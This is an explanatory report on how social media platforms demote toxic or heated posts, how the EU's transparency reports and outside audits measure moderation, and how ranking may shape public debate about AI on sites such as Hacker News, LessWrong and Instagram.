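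In this model, the platform decides what share of toxic posts to remove. Bao and Liu warn that a system driven by user flags could silence the minority more directly, because the dominant group could flag unpopular opinions as toxic.

The model omits much of the case for civility rules, because its platform removes toxic posts but not abusive reactions. Bao and Liu acknowledge that removing some reactions would make a hostile audience less discouraging. This can reverse the result. If a dislike hurts only half as much as a like pleases, both camps in the example write more once the toxic posts are gone. On this reasoning, a site trying to avoid silencing its minority should concentrate on hostile replies, as Bluesky does.

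There is little evidence from real users on either side. Bao and Liu cite a survey in which about 22% of creators held back content about themselves or their beliefs to avoid negative reactions. That supports their assumption about authors, but it fits equally well with the view that abuse silences people. They also cite research on Reddit's 2020 ban of several toxic communities. Some former members became more active, but most posted less or stopped, especially the less toxic members. Closing a community is much harsher than demoting a post, because members lose the place where they used to write.

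Hiding offensive comments on Nextdoor did not lead people to write more, and the number of posts and replies did not change significantly among participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. But a change among the few people who attract most of the abuse may not show up in averages like these.

### How much rudeness pays

Writers also learn from the attention they get. In *The Politics Attention Makes*, Törnberg (2026) trained models to predict likes and shares from the wording of a post, after adjusting for the author's follower count and the time of posting. The data were about 813,000 posts from X, 500,000 from Bluesky and 950,000 from Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that mostly show the newest posts first.

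The predicted reward rose with toxicity up to a score of about 0.14 on X and about 0.31 on Bluesky, then fell. The most rewarded 1% of posts on X had a median toxicity score of 0.039, compared with 0.065 for posts in general. On Mastodon, by contrast, the most toxic tenth of posts did unusually well, but few posts there were very toxic.

Among posts on X without links, those with insults or attacks on identity tended to get more shares, while those with respect or nuance tended to get fewer. Nuance went with more views on X, however, and insults made little difference to views.

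Attention peaks at toxicity scores far below the thresholds that operators usually choose. A filter set at 0.8 therefore removes posts that were already losing attention and leaves up the mildly rude ones, which get the most. To remove the incentive, an operator would have to penalize posts with low scores as well, and ranking them slightly lower would do less damage than hiding them.

Törnberg did not run an experiment, so mildly rude posts may do well for other reasons, such as their topics. The models also predicted rewards only moderately well, with correlations of about 0.3 on X and Bluesky and 0.58 on Mastodon.

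In a further test, a language model rewrote nine neutral statements in several styles, and the reward models picked the version likely to get the most attention. When the rewrites could depart further from the original, the chosen versions were more personal and less civil. One notice about a public consultation became a vow that officials would not be able to ignore "us". People may not write this way, but those who study their own statistics would receive the same signals.

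### Whether arguments became harder to find

None of these experiments measured whether important arguments became harder to find. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* leaves the number and toxicity of political posts people saw to a companion study, but its design gives some idea of what readers may have lost.

The ranking based on agreement between the parties replaced every post it recognized as political among the main-feed posts it processed. It kept politics at no less than 15% of the feed, so the amount of political content may not have fallen. But the replacements came largely from news organizations, civil society groups, state governors and members of Congress, so posts from institutions displaced posts from friends and neighbours. From 14 November, the ranking also stopped adding posts about local politics. A senator's post about the federal budget could have replaced a resident's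 post about the waste incinerator. The ranking built on stereotypes filtered out replacement posts that were pessimistic, strongly partisan or of interest to few people, and many warnings about a local danger fit that description.

The outcome measures would not have detected such a loss. The news quiz used headlines from the top stories of the previous two weeks, which reach people in many ways besides their feeds. A participant could answer every question correctly without having seen any argument from the people who live next to the incinerator.

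*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, examines what people believe about everyone else. If a feed shows more hostile posts than people typically write, readers may conclude that hostility is normal. Participants used Bluesky for eight weeks with a feed the researchers assigned them. In weekly surveys, they estimated what percentage of posts were toxic political content and how acceptable other users found such posts. They also gave their views on six political issues, including abortion and gun ownership, and said whether they would sign a petition or join a march for a cause. The surveys had no question about whether participants had come across the main arguments on either side of those issues.

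Researchers could test this directly. Before an experiment, they could list the main claims in a few disputes, with help from people on each side. They could then record which claims appear in the first fifty posts under each ranking, and later ask participants which ones they remember. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* already has much of the data needed to identify which claims appeared, because its extension recorded the 196 million items that participants saw in their feeds.

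## What transparency reports and audits can show

Researchers who want to know what people saw on a platform mostly have to ask volunteers to record it. The platforms hold complete records, and European law now requires the largest ones to publish some figures about their moderation.

### The duty to explain a demotion

The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts a post, including by demoting it, to tell the author why. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, each "statement of reasons" must refer to the law or term of service behind the decision. The Commission has published anonymized copies in a database since September 2023. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report on their moderation every six months. They have had to use a common template since July 2025,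 and the first reports using it came out in February 2026.

Users can appeal against restrictions, including shadow bans. In two years, they appealed against 165 million moderation decisions, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Authors are unlikely to appeal against a demotion they haven't been told about, and a platform must tell them only when it restricts a post for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms. X's formula lowers the score of any post that a reader seems likely to report, whether or not the post breaks a rule, and X could reasonably call this ordinary ranking. Treating every such penalty as a restriction would be unworkable. A site that subtracts six times the toxicity score takes 0.3 points from a comment scoring 0.05, so it would have to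 send almost every author an explanation.

Grüning and Katsaros describe a Facebook system that hid or deleted comments according to a continuous score for rule-breaking. The system notified people when it deleted their comments, which made them less likely to post similar ones. Hiding comments had no significant effect.

### What the database contains

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the 630 million statements that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Each statement describes a decision but doesn't include or identify the post.

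A TikTok entry from May 2026 in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) shows how little an entry can reveal. TikTok had removed a post on its own initiative under its misinformation rule. It explained the removal with a general passage about people having different opinions and TikTok trying to ground conversations in facts, so readers can't tell whether the post was about vaccines, an election or a celebrity's death. The database also lists this removal under "Visibility restriction", so anyone counting demotions has to separate them from removals first.

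X submits statements to the database only about illegal content. Its own report lists 20.87 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found none of them in the database. The database therefore doesn't show how X applies its policy of limiting the reach of posts that break its rules. Other platforms' totals also differ between their own reports and the database. TikTok reported 259 million such actions but submitted 169 million to the database, while Facebook's two totals were within about 7% of each other. The researchers can't tell whether the gaps come from errors or from different ways of counting.

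### The first standardized reports

The new reports must include error rates for automated moderation. They give precision (the share of flagged posts that deserved flagging), recall (the share of posts deserving a flag that got one) and accuracy (the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave a post alone). The table combines the platforms' figures, as Trujillo and colleagues give them, with appeal outcomes from the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government analysis of the same reports.

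| Platform, July to December 2025 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Complaints that led to a full or partial reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 30% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 40% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 46% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 6% |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 27% |

Because violations are rare, Facebook can report nearly perfect accuracy while missing almost half of them. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, and the software catches 520 of them and wrongly flags 22 others, it makes 502 mistakes in a million decisions, an accuracy of 99.95%.

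Taken literally, YouTube's recall means that its systems catch 15 in every 10,000 violations by users. YouTube reported 99.96% recall for advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two figures are comparable, so the platforms probably don't measure recall in the same way.

Reversal rates also don't directly measure how often a platform makes mistakes. X's 6% is low partly because three out of four complaints to X never reached a decision. Among those that did, X reversed about a quarter. A high reversal rate can also overstate the error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 90 of the removals are mistakes. If half of the 90 authors complain, along with a tenth of the other 910, the platform gets 136 complaints. If it decides them all correctly, it reverses 45 of those removals, or 33%, although only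 9% of all its removals were mistakes.

Limits on a post's visibility made up more than half of the actions that TikTok and Pinterest reported. This category covers recommending a post less, keeping it out of search and putting a warning screen over it, according to the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. The rules behind the decisions are often unclear too. Facebook labelled 70% of its own-initiative decisions "other", Instagram 49% and TikTok 29%. Across the eight platforms, about 240 million decisions were labelled this way.

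### Meta's estimate of its own mistakes

In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its recent removals might have been mistakes, and promised to make fewer. It now publishes a global precision figure, which averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This means that roughly one decision in eleven on Facebook and one in twelve on Instagram was wrong, slightly below the low end of the 2025 estimate.

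Meta also gives a much smaller figure, saying it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025 (quoted in Social Media Today). Both figures can be correct, because one is a share of removals and the other a share of all posts, nearly all of which Meta leaves up. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, the journalist Hannah Nightingale reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, a combined total of more than 570,000 a day.

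According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff estimate precision by relabeling a sample of the posts that the company acted on. Sometimes two people check a post, and a third settles any disagreement. They judge the posts by Meta's rules, so an outsider who thinks a rule unfair would count more mistakes. The EU report gives Facebook a precision of 96%, but only for automated decisions in Europe, while the global figure includes decisions by human reviewers.

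Meta may also have made fewer mistakes partly by removing less. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (August 2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. A drop in the error rate from 20% to 9% would have reduced mistakes by only 55% if Meta had kept removing the same number of posts. The figures cover different places and months, so this is only a rough check. It fits a finding by the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar, cited in the Danish analysis, that Meta cut its moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025.

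For each rule, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists how many posts the company acted on, how many of those decisions users appealed and how many posts it restored, either after an appeal or after finding an error itself.

Meta's precision figure covers posts that Meta acted on for breaking its rules. It therefore excludes borderline posts, which Meta demotes even though they break no rule.

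### Counting decisions instead of readers

The number of posts a platform demotes is a poor guide to the effect of those demotions. In a hypothetical example, platform A demotes 1,000 posts that would each have had 100 views, and halves their views. Platform B demotes 10 posts that would each have had 100,000 views, and cuts their views by 90%. A's report lists a hundred times as many demotions, but A's posts lose 50,000 views in total and B's lose 900,000.

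The reports also sort decisions by the rule that a post broke, not by its topic. Suppose a platform lists 10,000 demotions for harassment. If 6,000 of those posts were about immigration, the platform has made a large difference to that debate, but the published row would be the same if the posts had been spread over celebrity gossip, football and computer games.

### Testing demotion from outside

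The most direct test is to publish the same claim in two tones. An auditor could write "The plant switched off its filters on 14 nights last year" and "Those lying clowns switched off the plant's filters on 14 nights last year", then write similar pairs on a dozen subjects, from immigration to gardening. The auditor would open accounts of equal age and size, randomly assign which account posts each version and when, and record views hourly. If the heated posts get half as many views as the calm ones on every subject, the platform probably penalizes tone alone. If the gap is wider on immigration, something about that subject adds to the penalty.

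The number of posts matters because views vary a great deal. If about two thirds of posts get between a quarter and four times the typical number of views, the auditor needs about 60 posts in each tone to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of views at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a loss of a fifth takes about 600 in each tone.

Readers also react to the wording, and their reactions change the ranking. A heated post could lose views because a classifier penalized it or because people scrolled past. The researchers who tested Twitch's filter avoided this problem by sending messages to private streams, but feeds have no private equivalent. Platforms also ban test accounts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of an audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, the bans came too quickly for the researchers to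 run the audit. A faulty proxy service that placed some accounts in the wrong country may have caused the bans.

When a site shows everyone the same list, auditors don't need test accounts. They can record the list at regular intervals and compare expected with actual ranks, as Shirriff did with Hacker News. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) followed Reddit's r/popular feed for eleven months, and akyuu (2026), in *Stories removed from the Hacker News Front Page, updated in real time*, shared a public tracker of stories that disappear from the front page. Like Shirriff's data, a tracker can show when a story disappeared but not who or what caused the disappearance. Expected ranks are harder to calculate for a personal feed because they depend on predictions about one reader. X, for example, has published its weights but not the trained model.

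Tests for hidden accounts are simpler. The tester looks for an account in search results, suggestions and reply threads, both logged out and from an unconnected account, and repeats the search over several days. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* summarizes a 2023 study in which Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes ran such tests repeatedly on about 25,000 American Twitter accounts. They found that few accounts were hidden and that most of those were bot-like. But an account can pass all these tests even if its posts have dropped from fifth to fortieth place in other people's feeds.

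Feed data from volunteers can reveal when ranking has moved posts down. A browser extension records the position of each post, and researchers can compare that order with a newest-first list, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) points out that test accounts allow closer control but may not behave like people, so recordings from real users are a useful check. The recordings don't include posts by strangers that the system considered and rejected, and volunteers may differ from other users.

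### A published audit of TikTok

For their TikTok study, Hazem Ibrahim and Tewoflos Girmay looked for demotion in public view counts. They chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of debates about American immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and the Palestinians. From 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded views and reactions every hour on 2,753 of the accounts' videos. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

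When the researchers compared all the hourly records together, one side of the Israel topic appeared to have less reach, with odds of more than 10¹⁴⁰ to one against chance. That result was wrong because hourly records of one video are nearly identical, so counting each as new evidence is like polling one person a hundred times. Many claims of shadow banning arise from this kind of comparison. To check the method, the researchers assigned accounts to sides at random, which removes any real difference, and the method still found a "significant" gap 95% of the time.

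The typical pro-Palestinian account posted mostly in Arabic and had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli account. Larger accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. When each account counted once, no difference in reach was significant.

The result does not rule out a large effect. If someone picked one pro-Trump and one anti-Trump account at random, the pro-Trump account would have greater reach about 54% of the time, where 50% means no difference. The uncertainty range is 33% to about 75%. For Israel and the Palestinians, the estimate is 53%, with a range of 30% to 76%. The immigration comparison had only 11 accounts, too few to show much.

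Videos critical of Trump or supportive of the Palestinians got more likes, shares and saves per view. Ibrahim and Girmay think these videos have more engaged audiences, but acknowledge that demotion is still possible. Demotion could itself raise these rates, because if TikTok stopped showing a video to strangers, most of the remaining viewers would be fans, who react more.

The audit also compares opposing sides of the same topic. If TikTok demoted everything about Gaza equally, both sides would lose the same share of their views and the comparison would show no difference.

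### An audit of topic suppression

An audit that could detect this would need the platform's help. Researchers would first list the main claims, as suggested above for feed experiments, but this time on perhaps thirty subjects, some contested and some not. The platform would then switch off its civility penalties for a random 1% of readers for a month. Researchers would compare how often each group saw each subject and which of the listed claims it saw. The table shows invented results.

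| Subject | Views per 1,000 readers, penalty off | Views per 1,000 readers, penalty on | Listed claims reaching readers, penalty off | Listed claims reaching readers, penalty on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 500 | 490 | 20 | 20 |
| Immigration | 500 | 400 | 20 | 19 |
| Local disputes | 50 | 45 | 20 | 12 |

Immigration loses a fifth of its views but only one claim, because thousands of people repeat each argument. Local disputes lose a tenth of their views but eight claims, because often only one person has made a given claim. Counting only views would wrongly suggest that immigration is more affected.

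The researchers should also ask both groups how much abuse they encountered and whether they held back from posting, because the penalties may do more good than harm. People who post would barely notice a change that affected only 1% of their readers, so testing how they respond would require switching off the penalty for whole communities.

Without an experiment, researchers could use the platform's logs to estimate how much the penalties change the ranking. For a sample of readers, they would need the posts the system considered, each post's score before and after every penalty, its final position, and whether the reader saw it. They could then re-sort the lists without the penalties and count the posts that moved.

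The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data like this to study systemic risks, which include harm to civic debate. They must belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge. Researchers have had difficulty getting even public data. According to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that the two companies had failed to give researchers adequate access to it. Meta denied any breach, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025), and TikTok said it was committed to transparency.

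The access rules cover data that a platform holds, so researchers probably can't make a company switch off a ranking penalty, but they could ask for the results of tests it has already run, such as Facebook's trials of demoting political content in 2021 and 2022.

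## Effects on public debate about AI

An audit of this kind could also settle whether civility ranking distorts debate about AI. To show distortion, it would have to find that AI threads, or posts on one side of the debate, lose more visibility than equally popular posts on other subjects. No platform has published such a result. A few people have measured related things, such as how often AI stories reach the top of a front page. Other claims are inferred from how ranking systems treat other subjects, and many are only suspicions.

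The likely effect on AI debate depends on which signal a site uses. Seckin and colleagues found that Reddit posts about AI were often controversial but drew fairly civil replies, unlike posts about abortion. A toxicity filter should therefore demote fewer AI threads than abortion threads. A heat signal that counts comments, like Hacker News's flamewar penalty, could penalize AI threads much more, since it also demotes long civil threads. The simulated deletion of toxic political tweets provides little evidence about AI debate because its data end months before ChatGPT appeared.

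### AI stories on Hacker News

Hacker News is the best-documented place to look, because anyone can see a story's votes, comments and rank. *Show HN* (beekthos, 2026) introduces a website that counts words in the titles of submitted stories. The word "AI" appeared in 14.4% of titles in 2026, up from 10.9% in 2025. Adding terms such as "LLM" and the names of AI models and companies raises the 2026 figure to 21.9%.

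Counting AI stories by their titles misses some of them. In a July 2025 discussion, users debated whether Hacker News should split into one site for AI and another for everything else. Simon Willison responded with a filter, written by an OpenAI model in a couple of minutes, that hid stories with "llm" or "ai" in their titles. One user found that four of the 14 stories on the filtered page were still about AI. The top one announced a "new agentic IDE", a programming tool built around AI.

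AI stories seem to make up a larger share of the top stories on Hacker News than of submissions. In *How much of HN is AI?*, lcamtuf (2026) looked at the top five stories on each day of February 2026 and found only three days without an AI story. On two days, AI stories took four of the five places. If the top five had been drawn at random from submissions, 21.9% of which were about AI, about eight of the 28 days would have had none. lcamtuf used a looser definition of an AI story than a word list, but the difference still makes a heavy penalty on AI as a subject unlikely. A lighter penalty remains possible, since a story that falls from first place to fourth is still in the top five.

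Critical stories don't seem to do badly either. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach used software to classify the tone of 32,000 posts. The negative ones averaged 35.6 points, compared with 28 for all posts. If 65% were negative, the rest must have averaged about 14. Most of the negativity was criticism of technology or scepticism about announcements, and little was personal abuse.

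This finding is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that Hacker News buries criticism. Moderators or software can demote a story after it has collected points, but a story demoted early loses readers who would have voted for it. If the site routinely demoted critical stories within an hour or so, they would be unlikely to average more points than other stories. However, the study covers every subject, so a complaint about a database counts the same as a warning about AI. It also can't establish that the negative tone attracted the votes, because controversial subjects may attract both.

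Users nevertheless suspect bias, though none of those cited here offered any counts. In the January 2026 discussion that akyuu started, one user recalled huge threads praising Elon Musk and complained that users now flag stories about him or Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, as political. Another called flagging a "heckler's veto", because a few flags can sink a story and people who defend it in the comments can also set off the flamewar penalty. Some users were tired of AI. One wanted both camps to repeat the same opinions less, and another was sick of programmers announcing that they don't need AI.

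### What the log of removed stories misses

That discussion was about the public log of stories that vanish from the front page. ecosyste.ms reproduces the log's rule. Every minute, a program fetches the top 90 stories and compares them with the 30 that were on the front page a minute earlier. If one of the 30 is no longer among the 90, the program treats it as removed by somebody and adds it to the log. It deletes the entry if the story returns to the front page.

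Penalties for heat usually push a story down less than that. The log would not have included the Chromebook article that Shirriff saw fall from 5th place to 22nd, or Fisher's post about his parents, which fell to 26th. The log is a better record of stories that users or moderators removed outright.

To judge whether removals from the front page are biased against a topic, its share of the removals should be compared with its share of front-page stories. One user had the impression that the log of removals consists mostly of politics and AI. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 front-page stories are removed in a month and that 40 of the 100 are about AI. If 450 of the 1,000 stories were about AI, then 9% of the AI stories were removed, compared with 11% of the others. Comparing the 40% with AI's share of all submissions, say 22%, would wrongly suggest bias against AI.

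Nobody appears to have published an analysis of penalties on AI stories. A good analysis would compare stories' expected and actual ranks, as Shirriff did. It would use vote counts from just before each drop in rank, because a demoted story stops getting votes. It would also separate stories that criticize their subject from those that don't. The table shows invented results.

| Average places lost to penalties | Critical stories | Favourable stories |
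|---|---|---|
| AI | 12 | 5 |
| Other technology | 8 | 3 |

Here critical stories about AI lose seven more places than favourable ones. For stories about other technology the gap is five places, so only two of the seven places are specific to AI. Comparing only the AI stories would make the whole gap look like bias about AI.

Users may also flag AI stories because they think a language model wrote them. Hacker News bans AI-generated text in its own comments but not in linked articles, yet users often flag articles they think are AI-written. The moderator dang keeps a list of readers' complaints about such articles to send to authors who ask why theirs were flagged. If people who like AI use it more for writing, these flags would fall mainly on favourable stories, although nobody has measured this.

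The site plans to ask users why they are flagging a post, with choices such as spam, off-topic, mean or AI-generated. Published totals for each reason, broken down by subject, would show how often users object to tone and how often to AI-generated text. Some users would no doubt choose "off-topic" for an opinion they disliked.

### Rules on LessWrong and the EA Forum

Much of the specialist argument about AI risk takes place on two smaller forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong began as a site about clear reasoning and now hosts much research and debate on AI. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often conclude that they should work on AI risk.

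LessWrong's moderators choose which new posts to promote to "frontpage" status, preferring those that will still be useful in a few years and that try to explain instead of persuade. Other posts stay on their authors' personal blogs within the site, where they are less prominent. The aim is to keep politics and the day's news from filling the home page. A courteous post urging readers to support an AI bill before next week's vote would fail both tests, though an essay on why such bills tend to fail might pass. The rule therefore somewhat reduces the visibility of AI policy campaigners, both supporters and opponents of the bill, however calmly they write.

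In 2023, after ChatGPT had brought many newcomers who wanted to talk about AI, the moderators also introduced automatic rate limits. These restrict how often someone can post if their recent posts and comments have attracted too many downvotes, but don't affect how each comment is ranked. The moderators reasoned that they couldn't personally read and answer everything the newcomers wrote, and that a stream of weak comments would drive good contributors away.

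Critics object that votes partly measure popularity. Someone who thinks fears about AI are overblown may collect downvotes from a community that mostly disagrees, and then be unable to answer the replies. LessWrong partly guards against this by having readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, and counting only the quality vote towards the limit on commenting. This works only to the extent that readers keep the two judgements separate, and people tend to think that arguments they agree with are better.

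This remains a suspicion, but it would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could collect a few hundred comments on each side of the argument about AI risk, ask people with no stake in it to rate their quality, and see whether equally good comments get equal votes. If sceptical comments get fewer votes, the rate limits will restrict sceptics more.

In early 2023, the EA Forum's staff made a different change, moving posts about the movement itself, such as disputes over its leaders and culture, into a separate section of the home page. This followed months of argument after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. The staff argued that such posts get more votes than they deserve because almost everyone has an opinion about the community, while few people can judge a technical post.

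Suppose 600 visitors to the forum feel able to judge a post about a leader's conduct and 15% of them vote for it. It gets 90 votes. If only 60 feel able to judge a post about detecting deception in AI models and half of them vote for it, it gets 30. The technical post ranks lower, even though a much larger share of the people who could judge it voted for it.

Critics replied that the forum was making scrutiny of the movement's leaders less visible just when that scrutiny was most needed. The change probably helps research and policy posts about AI, which no longer compete with posts about scandals. But it may hurt posts about the people and funders behind AI safety work if moderators classify them as community disputes. Like Meta's rule on politics, the change applies to a subject regardless of tone.

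### Which statements survive a consultation

Organizers of public consultations on AI also filter what people write, first by moderating it and then by counting votes. In 2023, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them using Polis, a tool that groups people by how they vote.

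Moderators removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, repetitive or irrelevant. Anthropic then chose among the rest with a form of bridging-based ranking that multiplies the groups' approval rates, with a small correction for groups with few votes. If 70% of each group approves of a statement, it scores 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If 95% of one group and 45% of the other approve, it scores 0.43, although the average approval is also 70%.

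Most statements won broad agreement, and Anthropic used them to write a set of principles and train a model. Anthropic left out the divisive ones, including statements about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. This is defensible, because picking either side would have overruled a large part of the public. But as a result, the principles give the least guidance on the questions people disagree about most, and a reader of the finished list can't see that there was a dispute.

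In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to compare answers from AI models rather than submit statements, and looked for places where participants' preferences differed from its written rules. OpenAI's staff then decided which differences should lead to changes. In both exercises, the company decided what to do with participants' opinions.

### When the owner of the feed also builds AI

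Most of the large sites that rank posts about AI belong to companies that sell AI. Elon Musk controls X and xAI. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, develop their own models. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and sells AI assistants to businesses that use LinkedIn. Each company could gain from demoting criticism of its products, and none has published data that would let outsiders rule this out.

Platform owners have mixed incentives when ranking criticism of AI. Musk competes with OpenAI and Google, so he would benefit from a feed that demoted complaints about Grok and promoted complaints about ChatGPT. Angry arguments about AI also keep people on a site, which gives every owner a reason not to demote criticism.

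There is evidence that one of these companies has used its control over traffic against rivals. In August 2023, The Washington Post found that X delayed links to several competitors, including Facebook, Instagram and Bluesky, by about five seconds. X began to remove the delays the same day. This case involved competition between social networks and affected links, not ranking. No comparable evidence exists for debate about AI, so the claim that owners have acted on their interests there is a suspicion.

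Hacker News has a similar conflict, since its owner, Y Combinator, invests in AI companies. In the 2025 discussion, one user doubted that the site would ever separate out AI news, because the news benefits those companies. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, was president of Y Combinator when he wrote *An Update on Hacker News* (Altman, 2014), which thanked users for downvoting and flagging material that broke the guidelines. The moderators say that they intervene less when a story reflects badly on Y Combinator or a company it has funded. Outsiders can't verify this, but users' votes are a simpler explanation for the prominence of AI on the front page.

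Researchers could test whether X protects its owner's chatbot, Grok, by posting pairs of identical complaints, such as one about a wrong medical answer, that name Grok in one version and ChatGPT in the other. If the Grok version got fewer views, X might be protecting Grok, or readers might care less about it. Posting the same pairs on Bluesky, whose owner sells neither chatbot, would help separate the two explanations. A much larger gap on X would make the owner's interest a more plausible cause, although the two sites also have different users.

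### A blocked campaign in India

Meta's treatment of campaigners against AI data centres in India looks at first like a technology company protecting its industry. Google and the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, plan very large data centres around Visakhapatnam, a port city also known as Vizag. On 19 May 2026, the Environmental Reporting Collective, an international network of journalists, posted a video in which Dalit families, who belong to the communities at the bottom of the caste system, described pressure to give up their land for Google's project. The video had drawn more than 2.6 million views when Instagram blocked it in India on 22 May, according to The News Minute's *Video on people displaced for Vizag Google data centre blocked by Meta*.

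On 31 May, Instagram restricted two posts by the Human Rights Forum, a civil rights group, including one that publicized a petition. The group's *HRF Statement on Content Restrictions Targeting Criticism of Proposed Data Centers* (2026) also reports that Instagram had blocked at least 20 videos from 11 accounts within a week. In September, Instagram restricted the whole account of a campaign called Stop Vizag Data Centers, after restricting nine of its posts, according to The News Minute's *Censorship strikes* (2026).

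Meta gave legal reasons in its notices. The notice about the video cited the government or law enforcement and Section 79(3)(b) of India's Information Technology Act. Under that section, a platform can lose its legal protection if it leaves up material that the authorities have told it to remove. Stop Vizag Data Centers says Meta told it that the restriction was required under India's Information Technology Rules.

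Information from X independently supports this explanation in the case of the petition. On 30 May the company told the Human Rights Forum that police in Guntur, another city in the state, had asked it to act against a post about the petition. X had not restricted the post when the group published its statement two days later. The reason for the action against the campaign's whole account is less certain, because the evidence is the campaign's own report of Meta's message, and no authority has been named.

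None of the notices mentioned rudeness. The News Minute's *AP govt seeks to restrict HRF social media posts* reports that the post on X called the project an "assault" on the city, which is strong but ordinary campaign language. One of the petition's factual claims was that a site lies barely 120 metres from a drinking-water reservoir. That sentence contains nothing a toxicity classifier is meant to flag.

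The case is also poor evidence that companies act on their conflict of interest. Meta competes with Google, although it too builds data centres for AI. The video criticized a Google project, yet the full report remained available on Google's YouTube, according to Reporters Without Borders' *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram*.

Restrictions of this type have become far more common in India. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content there between January and June 2026, compared with 28,000 in the same months of 2025. The government says that most takedowns over the past two years concerned fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. The Software Freedom Law Centre, an Indian digital rights group, found that most of the content taken down after youth protests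 in May was political. These figures do not show how much of the content concerned data centres.

Reporters Without Borders cites an April report in The Hindu that Meta now restricts content in India automatically and at scale to comply with local law. Automatic systems can make mistakes, so a post may be restricted without a government order. After Instagram blocked posts by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, government sources told Telangana Today (2026) that the ministry was not involved and that Instagram's own system had flagged the posts by mistake. Instagram restored the posts, but Meta did not explain the block.

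What an author can do about a restricted post depends on why it was restricted. Someone whose post has a high toxicity score can rewrite it or ask the platform to change its threshold. Neither helps against a government order, which the author has to challenge in court. X tells users which authority made a request, but Meta's notice to journalists about their video said only that the request came from the government or law enforcement, so they didn't know whose order to contest.
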